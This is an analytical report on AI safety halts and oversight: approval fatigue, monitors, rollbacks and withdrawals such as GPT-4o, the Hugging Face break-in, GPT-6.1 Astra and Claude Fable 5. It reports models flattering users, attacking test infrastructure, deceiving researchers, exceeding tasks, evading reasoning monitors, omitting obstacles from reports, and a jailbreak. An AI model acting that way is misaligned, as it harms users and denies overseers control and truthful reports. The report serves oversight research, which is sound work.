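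The most direct test concerns Claude Code, which by default used to ask its user to approve each command that could change something. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command partway through a session. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. A classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

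Fatigue seems to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not most of the failure, because testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and some may not have understood the commands. Anthropic also sells the classifier that did best in the comparison. The study is still strong evidence that routine human approval is a weak safeguard, but it is weaker evidence that fatigue is the reason.

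Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97% of these requests, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work. They may reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety. Even so, people seem to engage more when software asks them rarely and about something important.

### Remedies

Reducing false alarms is the obvious remedy for alert fatigue, but it can let more dangerous actions through. Claude Code's classifier first makes a quick decision, then reasons at length about anything the first stage flags. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the second stage cut wrong blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

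Screening out minor warnings beforehand gives less clear results. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, clinics linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals had screened their drug-interaction warnings this way, and doctors accepted 40% of the 24,849 that remained. That is far higher than the 8% in the Saudi hospital, but the clinics and that hospital differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to screening. In a sample of 496 overrides from the doctors who overrode warnings most often, reviewers judged 68.2% appropriate.

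The San Francisco hospital already sorted its alarms into tiers by severity, and only 15% of them made a sound. That still left 187 audible alarms per bed per day, and the top tier included the asystole alarm, which was wrong two times out of three. Tiers determine which alarms interrupt people, so they help only if the alarms in the top tier are accurate.

Judging by the same hospital's records, a delay could prevent many alarms, although Drew and colleagues did not test one. In the cardiac unit, 91% of the alarms for one sign of poor blood supply to the heart stopped within a minute. Doctors consider this sign meaningful only if it lasts at least that long, so a one-minute delay would remove most of these alarms with little loss. A 30-second delay on ventricular tachycardia alarms would silence 156 of the 168 real ones, but the other 12, all life-threatening, would sound half a minute late.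 An AI company can likewise wait for a second hour of data before acting on a slightly raised rate of insults, but a delay is useless when an agent is about to delete a database.

Grouping repeated alerts also looks promising on these records. One patient's persistent irregular heartbeat set off 15,296 alarms, and Drew and colleagues recommend sounding this alarm only when the condition starts or ends. The same patient set off another 15,433 alarms because their heart rate hovered just above the standard limit of 130 and nobody raised the limit. Making one person responsible for each alarm's settings might have prevented this, but the study didn't test that either.

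Companies could also send fewer decisions to people. Microsoft has argued for referring only higher-impact or uncertain actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the theoretical argument that if each request makes a reviewer less careful, sending every request can be less safe than sending a selection. For example, a reviewer might catch 90% of the dangerous actions when reading five requests a day, but only 5% when reading 500. If the five most suspicious requests contain half of the dangerous actions, reading only those catches 45% of the total, nine times as many as reading all 500. The advantage disappears if the software is bad at picking the five.

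### Does fatigue favour automatic halts?

The argument for automatic halts is simple: a rule applies the same limit at the end of a night shift as at the start. The earlier calculation for the chatbot assumed that the engineer on call responds within half an hour. Suppose that the engineer ignores a share $q$ of such calls, and that an ignored call waits six hours for the morning team. The average wait in hours is then

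$$D = 0.5(1-q) + 6q = 0.5 + 5.5q.$$

Halting at once becomes the better choice if the engineer ignores about three-quarters of calls, given the original break-even wait of 4.6 hours. The cheaper fallback lowers that wait to 1.9 hours, and halting at once is then better if the engineer ignores only about a quarter. At $p = 15\%$, the engineer is in a similar position to the students in the 10% group, who ignored 84% of alarms when they couldn't check them and hardly any when they could. A company that makes the flagged answers quick to read may therefore gain as much as one that automates the halt.

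An automatic halt also changes what happens if nobody responds, because a halted chatbot stays off while a running one keeps answering. But someone still has to decide whether to restart it, and that person can tire too. If OpenAI leaves the decision to users and only 6% of halts are correct, as in one of the earlier rough estimates, a user who has approved 15 harmless restarts is unlikely to examine the sixteenth closely.

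The main objection to automatic halts is that people switch off a rule that keeps stopping their work. Claude Code's users did something similar with its approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests, and 48% of active users of the command-line version have rules that allow practically any command. This is not direct evidence about halts, but a wrong halt is more annoying than an approval request, so the objection is plausible.

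People can also weaken a rule one exception at a time. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traces nine years of changes to a public collection of rules for detecting intruders. When a rule raised too many false alarms, its maintainers added an exclusion, a condition under which the rule does not raise an alarm. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. Many of these may deserve to stay, but maintainers have an immediate reason to add an exclusion and no one is responsible for removing it. If the chatbot's company exempted answers that quote the crime novel, the exemption would probably remain after the novel stopped being popular. If exemptions expired unless renewed, someone would at least have to review them.

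The objection is weaker when a wrong halt does little harm. If Claude Code's classifier blocks a harmless action, the agent usually finds another way and loses one attempt. The agent stops and calls the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a 0.4% error rate, a session would reach 20 wrong blocks after about 5,000 checked actions. At the first stage's 8.5% error rate, it would reach 20 after about 235, and many more users would try to turn the classifier off.

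How well the hospital evidence applies to an AI company depends on how many alarms its staff get. The six-hour alarm in the error-budget example would go off by mistake about once a month, which is too rare to cause fatigue. A monitor that wrongly stops 1% of agents' tasks makes about 10,000 mistakes per million tasks, which is closer to what staff in an intensive-care unit face. Fatigue is therefore a good reason to automate halts of single answers and tasks, but not the withdrawal of a whole model.

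Reviewers at an AI company also lack some of a nurse's advantages. A nurse can look at the patient, and the nurse scientists in San Francisco agreed on 95% of the alarms that two of them rated. People who review a chatbot's advice on mental health may never learn whether an alarm was false, so they can stop trusting a good monitor or keep trusting a bad one. The Singapore Consensus notes that Google DeepMind also expects attacks designed to wear reviewers out and cause "approval fatigue", so a company should limit how many alarms any one account can send to its reviewers.

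## Models rolled back or withheld after safety problems

A faulty model can stay in service because reviewers are tired, because the company has no check for the fault, or because its check doesn't cover the system that fails. OpenAI has described a case of the second kind from April 2025 and one of the third from July 2026. In September 2026, however, its tests found serious problems in a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company withheld it.

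### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, with an updated version. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's review.

OpenAI ran the new version on fixed sets of prompts that measure ability, personality and general usefulness. The results looked good, but none of these tests tracked sycophancy. The safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly measured whether a malicious user could get harmful help, but also covered sensitive questions, such as those about suicide. OpenAI had some tests for invented facts and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release.

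In-house experts also tested the new version by talking to it. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style, but some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, a live comparison with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. The company released the update because of the users' reactions, despite a few testers' misgivings, and a week later said that decision was wrong.

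The live comparison was a weaker check than it seemed. Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's live comparisons measure the same ratings, along with users' preferences between answers and how much they use the product. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good for people. The testers' unease came from a different kind of check, so it deserved more weight, even though it was vague.

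An automatic gate would not have stopped this release, because no measurement crossed a limit. Software set to release any version with good test results and a favourable live comparison would have released this one, without the discussion that OpenAI's staff had.

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. Staff monitored usage, internal signals and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they judged the model's behaviour unacceptable. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday they began rolling back to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

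Changing the system prompt is a useful step between leaving a model alone and rolling it back. It's fast and lets users keep the model, but it only works on faults that instructions can correct, and developers have little time to test the new prompt.

OpenAI's fast rollout did as much damage as its slow rollback. The company expanded the update from a small comparison to all users in about a day. If it had stopped at a tenth of ChatGPT's users over the weekend, complaints from those many millions of people should have been enough to reveal the problem, and everyone else would probably never have received the update.

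#### What became launch-blocking

OpenAI responded by promising to block a release over invented facts, deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if the only evidence is indirect or comes from testers' impressions and the live comparison looks good. Someone now has to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. The company also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it might let volunteers try some versions first.

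A rule that lets impressions block a release can't be fully automatic, because someone has to decide how much weight to give a vague worry. But the default can be set in advance, so that a tester's objection holds a release until someone has investigated it. This would delay some harmless changes, since testers often have misgivings about them, but a delay does little harm when users still have the old version. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch, so holding each for an extra week would have made users wait about five weeks in total for improvements.

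The new tests for sycophancy are worthwhile, but they address a failure that has already happened. OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the problem. The next combination of changes may cause a fault that nobody has a test for. The commitment to act on testers' impressions is therefore more valuable than any single new test, but it is also harder for outsiders to verify.

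### The Hugging Face incident and the training pause

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, during a test of the models' hacking ability. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model, according to *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026). GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, was not involved. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and OpenAI did so on 21 July, according to Fortune (2026).

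That order doesn't show which company noticed first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response but gives no detection time, and it leaves the lessons of the incident to a later technical report. Sherman dates the break-in to the week before OpenAI's announcement. If that is right, one of the two companies detected it within a few days.

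#### Signals that could have prompted an earlier response

OpenAI already had monitors that could have raised an alarm, but it had not applied them to every run in which a model could use tools. It had concentrated them on staff use of its leading models and on those models' main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported allegations of weak monitoring within days of the disclosure.

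OpenAI had also built safeguards for its customers that it now believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, would have prevented the incident. The claim is favourable to its own product, but OpenAI is also admitting that the safeguards were not in force where the models were running. Knight Capital made a similar mistake when it failed to connect its $2 million limit to the software that sent its orders.

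Developers leave off classifiers that block hacking when they test how well a model can hack, because the classifiers would keep them from seeing what the model can do. The most realistic tests of dangerous capabilities therefore run without the usual safeguards, and developers have to contain the model in some other way.

A different test could have given a warning. After the incident, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the hacking evaluation and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs. At that rate, the chance of seeing no attempt in ten runs is $0.44^{10}$, or about 0.03%, so ten runs before July would almost certainly have exposed the tendency. OpenAI designed the test with the benefit of hindsight, but it is a fairly obvious check for a model built to find security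 holes.

#### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work at different times. Much of it was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that scored highly.

| What OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the incident | A restricted way to run code returned fairly quickly, and other work resumed case by case |
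| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | After the incident | After two weeks |
| Internal work with Astra that fell short of new security rules | 7 August | As each piece of work met the rules; much of it was still waiting on 18 August |
| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Before 18 August | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | During the same period | Still on hold on 1 September |

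Before work could resume, staff had to isolate any program that runs code written by a model and cut riskier work off from the internet so that a single breach would not open a way out. They also had to extend monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. Before restarting the largest run, OpenAI wanted evidence from smaller ones that the model behaved as intended and that the safeguards worked. OpenAI gave no score that a model had to reach, so outsiders can't judge how demanding these conditions were.

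People made these decisions, although some were based on a written rule. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, committed it to pausing development once a model reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out this level for Astra, based on its tests and experts' assessments. The next day, it announced this conclusion and the pause in Astra work that did not meet the new rules.

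OpenAI has given slightly different accounts of its motives. In August, it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. In September, it wrote that it had paused training for two weeks after the incident to strengthen its systems. Both the incident and Astra's test results probably mattered, since the existing controls had failed to prevent the break-in and the tests showed that they would soon have to contain a more dangerous model.

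This was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. Anthropic, a competitor, suggested that its own safeguards prevent the behaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Axios also noted that every major AI developer had recently reported security incidents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for defence. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that outside advisers were helping with its review, which its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing.

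#### The 30-minute rule

The most specific change is a rule for pausing runs that a monitor has flagged. Classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated checks. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to prove the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the run.

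Halting when an alarm is unresolved puts the burden of proof in the right place, but the delay may still be too long. In the worst case that fits OpenAI's targets, a run would continue for an hour after the first sign of trouble. Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions in the July attack. One agent taking an action every second would need about five and a half hours to take 20,000 actions, so a pause after an hour would prevent most of the attack. Twenty such agents working together would finish in 17 minutes, before the pause. Britain's nuclear inspectors expect automatic protection against faults that develop in less than about half an hour, and by that standard a group of agents needs an automatic halt.

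The rule also depends on someone answering the page. Software could pause any run that nobody had cleared within the 30 minutes. The teams would keep their authority, and a run would not continue just because they were asleep. A training run paused by mistake can usually resume from its last saved copy, so the loss is mostly the time the computers sit idle.

OpenAI has gone further for customers, with a production monitor that can stop an agent's task without approval from anyone at the company. Automatic stops seem more necessary inside a laboratory, where models are newer, staff know less about them, and some tests require switching safeguards off. Cost may explain the difference, since wrongly stopping a training run idles a large number of chips, while wrongly stopping an agent ends one customer's task. The monitoring is already expensive. OpenAI estimates its cost at roughly 20% of that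 of the computing it covers.

### A gate before internal use

OpenAI also now requires an Astra model to pass what it calls a blocking alignment evaluation before the company's own staff may use the model. The evaluation tests whether the model behaves as intended, for example whether it respects security restrictions and stays within its assigned task. After GPT-4o, OpenAI had widened the list of problems that could block a launch, but a check at launch could not have protected Hugging Face, because the harm happened during testing.

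After a model passes, OpenAI restricts its use for a period before making it broadly available to staff as a coding agent. It also encrypts the saved copies of the model and limits who can open them. These rules apply whenever an Astra model works with tools, and OpenAI paused any internal work that did not yet comply. The arrangement resembles a canary rollout in which the company's own systems are exposed to the early risk.

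A blocking gate has an advantage over an alarm because a model that fails a test stays at its current stage. Nobody has to be woken up or order a halt against the wishes of colleagues who already rely on the model. Someone can still waive the requirement, but only deliberately.

The gate can't prevent accidents during the evaluation itself. The models that reached Hugging Face did so during a test, so a company needs to isolate its tests properly before adding more, or it will create more opportunities for the same accident. The tests may also miss a problem. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in evaluations, the monitors that read its reasoning did not catch it. Astra was following instructions in that experiment, and it was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions in OpenAI's other tests. Still, a model that passes this gate should begin with restricted use and continued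 monitoring.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld in September 2026

GPT-6.1 Astra is a simpler case because OpenAI found the problem before any customer had the model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model after internal testing showed that it fell short of safety standards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI's annual developer conference was due to start the next day.

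The concerns were whether the model did only what the user had authorised and whether it accurately told the user what it had done and failed to do. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarised a blunter report in *The Wall Street Journal* that in internal tests the model had disregarded instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

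These two faults make each other worse. If an agent exceeds its instructions but reports this honestly, the user can undo the damage and give it less access next time, but the user may not find out if the agent also misreports what it did. Both faults matter most in a model that works alone for long periods, and OpenAI had planned GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, as a major improvement in that kind of work.

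OpenAI chose to withhold the model without being forced to by a regulator or software. Nothing had to be switched off, and GPT-6 Astra, less than a month old, stayed in service, so customers lost only the improvements they had been expecting. Withholding the model was clearly right because it did little harm and the evidence of a fault was strong, and speed did not matter. An automatic halt would have added little except protection against managers overruling the test results before the conference.

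How far the model fell short is much less clear. CBS News quoted OpenAI as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which sounds like a near miss, but lying to researchers sounds like a serious failure. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, published the day after the announcement, included comments from two academics. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly defined the two areas of concern. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, said the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without scores or a threshold, outsiders could not compare the model with its predecessor or check a later one against the same threshold.

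The experts agreed that OpenAI was right to hold the model back but disagreed about what should follow. Baronchelli compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would expect a manufacturer to sell. Barez wanted independent oversight, so that such choices don't depend on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision a small step and asked for enforceable government rules. He thought talk of slowing down was irrelevant, while Baronchelli favoured slower deployment until developers have dealt with the risks.

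The comparison with brakes is persuasive about the decision, but a carmaker has to meet standards that other people wrote, and an inspector can measure a stopping distance. OpenAI chose the tests, set the passing threshold, ran the tests and announced the result itself. That makes Barez's argument stronger, even though the company made the right decision this time.

Barez also warned against simply training a model to do better on the tests where the problem appeared. This would improve the score but might leave the underlying cause in place. Baronchelli added that tests of a single agent may not predict what many agents do together, since group size can change the outcome.

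### How GPT-6.2 Astra scored

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after announcing that it was withholding GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, the safety report published with the release. GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work.

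Accurate reporting was one of the two areas that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. GPT-6.2 Astra reported less accurately on these tests than the model it replaced, but OpenAI released it anyway. This may have been reasonable, since failing to mention an obstacle can be much less serious than trying to deceive researchers, and GPT-6.2 may have been far better than GPT-6.1. OpenAI may also have lowered its standard for release. Outsiders could have distinguished between these possibilities if OpenAI had published a threshold.

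The similar scores are also weaker evidence than they look. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so an unchanged score means that developers are losing ground. That goes a little too far, because a model can recognise a test and behave the same way regardless. Still, a model that is better at spotting tests should need a better score to justify the same confidence.

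SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, found another fault before the release. It received early access on 26 October, and its testers asked the model for help with evading the screening meant to catch dangerous biological orders. One variant, which OpenAI had supplied without the separate classifiers that normally check requests, rarely refused. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that the testers delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November, including one that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers.

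Every variant with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so a gate that tested only the finished product would have passed the early version. SecureBio exposed the fault by testing one layer with another switched off. A company that plans to rely on several layers should do the same, or it may learn that a layer is missing only when the one in front of it fails. The case also shows that a failed check can lead to a repair instead of a withdrawal if it comes early enough.

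### Tay, Gemini and Grok

Other companies have withdrawn AI products after the public saw them fail:

| Case | Who noticed | Time to the halt | Who decided | What stopped | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that posted racist messages (March 2016) | Twitter users and journalists | About 16 hours after launch | Microsoft | The whole chatbot | Nothing at first; a different chatbot, Zo, later that year |
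| Google's Gemini, which drew historical figures with the wrong ethnicity (February 2024) | Users on social media | About three weeks after launch, but only days after complaints spread | Google | Pictures of people | Nothing for about six months, then a newer image model |
| Grok, xAI's chatbot, which praised Hitler on the social network X (July 2025) | Users of X | About 16 hours after a faulty update | xAI | Grok's written replies on X | Briefly, replies with images only; then written replies under changed instructions |

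Publicity seems to explain much of the difference in speed. Tay and Grok posted their worst messages publicly, and their owners acted within a day. GPT-4o flattered people in private conversations, where each user saw only a few answers and many presumably enjoyed them, and OpenAI needed three days to take its first step. Four cases can't establish this, but a company should expect outsiders to be slow to report failures that happen in private, so it needs to do more of its own checking for them.

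An automatic halt would have suited some of these cases better than others. A classifier can recognise praise for Hitler with few mistakes, so software could probably have stopped Grok's replies within minutes of the first few posts. It might have done the same for Tay, although classifiers were much cruder in 2016. The fault in Gemini's pictures was harder to detect automatically, because a racially mixed group is right for a modern office but wrong for a German army unit of 1943, and someone had to look at the request and know some history to tell the difference. For GPT-4o, there was no measurement that could have triggered a halt.

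Google's response was also appropriately narrow. It stopped Gemini from generating images of people and left the rest of the system running, while Microsoft took all of Tay offline. Tay only wrote posts, so Microsoft had no safe feature to keep running. A company that can disable one feature has less reason to hesitate before stopping it.

### Why automatic withdrawals rarely become public

In all six cases, people decided on the halt, and no failed safety check automatically removed a whole model from service. People also made the decision when Cruise's driverless taxis were taken off the road. The automatic safety halts that companies have described in detail are narrower, such as OpenAI's monitor stopping an agent's task or Anthropic's classifiers moving a request to another model.

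Publicly known withdrawals are a biased sample that underrepresents automatic ones. When software stops a bad version at 1% of users, most people never encounter it, journalists don't ask about it, and the company has no reason to announce it. A person usually decides to withdraw a version after automatic checks have missed the problem, and by then many users have seen it. About one in twenty of Meta's deployments fails, and most of these failures go unnoticed outside the company, although few are likely to involve a safety check.

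An example with invented numbers shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose companies halt 1,000 new AI versions in a year, 950 automatically and 50 by human decision. If one in 500 automatic halts becomes public and half of the human-decided ones do, the public learns of about two automatic halts and 25 human-decided ones. Automatic halts would then make up 95% of all halts but only about 7% of the known ones.

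The sample is also biased on speed and accuracy. In the known cases, halting the model took hours or days, partly because a halt after five minutes rarely makes the news. Wrong halts are missing too. If software withdrew a sound model overnight and an engineer restored it by morning, customers might notice only a short outage with no stated cause. The cases therefore can't show whether automatic halts do better than people, or how often they stop something harmless.

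Even decisions made by people don't always become public. The public knows about the GPT-6.1 Astra decision because it made the news and OpenAI confirmed it, and about the weak refusals in the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra because an outside tester reported them publicly. A company that quietly postpones a model for a month, or fixes it without outside testers, may leave no public record.

Companies could correct much of this by publishing counts. Microsoft did this for Gandalf, the program that stops bad updates in its cloud service, including how many of its alarms were correct. An AI developer could publish how many versions its safety checks stopped in a year, whether software or a person decided to stop each one, how many users had already received it, and how many of the stopped versions turned out to be safe.

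## Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5 and what withdrawal costs

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer, three days after releasing them. The US government had barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. No automatic rule triggered the halt. Anthropic restored Fable 5, the public model, after 19 days with a stricter safeguard.

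### Release, shutdown and return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June. It rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that blocked risky requests about cybersecurity and biology. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those requests instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

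On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the administration that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, mentioned a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them running. It received an order from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

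Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order in a letter. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreigners living in America, including some of Anthropic's staff.

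Americans could legally have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Checking its own account holders would not have been enough, because other companies build Fable 5 into their products, and a request sent through an American company's software may come from a person of any nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned customers that such indirect use could also violate the order.

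On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned earlier because the government could approve its users by name. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

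The letter set no test the models had to pass. It applied "until further notice", so the length of the halt depended on negotiation as well as the repair. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster reports of serious jailbreaks and staff for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

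### The dispute over the jailbreak

In his letter, Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use, but he didn't explain why these models posed such a risk. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, gave the fullest official explanation at a House committee hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Kessler said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Other departments had not reviewed the decision, because letters of this kind don't require it. According to S&P Global's account of the hearing, Kessler did not say what the evaluation had found.

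David Sacks, a White House adviser, said on the social network X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quoted an unnamed senior official who blamed the company's response to the problem. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

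The administration and Anthropic already distrusted each other. Officials told Axios in *They screwed us* (2026) that the administration had threatened export controls about two weeks earlier because a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had ended that access without any threat. Nolan also cites a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of already using the new jailbreak, but nobody has explained the basis for that suspicion.

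In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which had turned up a few simple, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic added that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers would have to stop releasing new leading models.

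Anthropic later said that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it.

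This evidence supports Anthropic's account of how dangerous the finding was. The company had a strong commercial interest in the result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. The government has offered nothing as specific. Fox Business reported, without giving an example, that the jailbreak gave access to the underlying model's full hacking abilities, which would contradict Anthropic's account.

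Anthropic's first statement mentioned only finding vulnerabilities and left out the exploit code. The company's list of what Fable 5 should block, published in July, includes developing exploits, so the safeguard had failed even if an attacker gained nothing from it.

In response to the claim that this standard would halt every new model, an administration official told Axios that other models didn't worry the government because none had reached the level of Mythos. On this view, a simple jailbreak matters even if it produces nothing new, because a cleverer request might get much more out of the same model. That worry was reasonable on Friday afternoon, before the government and Anthropic had examined the technique together, but it was a weak reason for 19 days offline once tests had shown that small, older models could do everything in the report.

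In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the less common view that the finding was not a real jailbreak but Anthropic should still have taken Fable 5 down when the government asked. He is right about the takedown if a pause would have lasted only a day or two, long enough to test the technique on other models. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have prevented the order. But Anthropic had no assurance that a pause would be short. Also, if a company withdrew a model whenever officials asked, without learning why, a competitor could easily get the model switched off by phoning those officials.

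### What customers lost

Nobody seems to have published a total for customers' losses. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, but many of them could switch to Opus 4.8, which stayed available along with the company's other models. This kept $C$ low in the earlier cost formula. Customers had also had access to Fable 5 for only three days, so few could have come to depend on it.

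A rough example with invented numbers shows how much the fallback matters. Suppose a company has 100 programmers, and Opus saves each of them two hours a day while Fable saves two and a half. The suspension covered about 12 working days, so switching to Opus would have lost the company about 600 hours of work. If every Claude model had gone offline, it would have lost about 3,000.

Some customers couldn't switch so easily. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every program that called the suspended models, including tools that automatically adopt the newest model, and to check whether other suppliers might still be passing requests to the suspended ones. Before moving work to Opus, they also had to check their contracts, data rules and any legal requirement to validate a new model. A hospital that has to validate a substitute has no fallback until the validation is finished. According to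 Nolan, Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals in Britain had been using Fable 5, but he didn't say what they used it for.

Security teams complained the most. Two days after the shutdown, more than a hundred executives from technology and security companies sent a letter asking the government to lift the order, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 signatories by the Tuesday. The letter said the order had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Bloomberg Government that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences, and had limited time to do so before attackers caught up.

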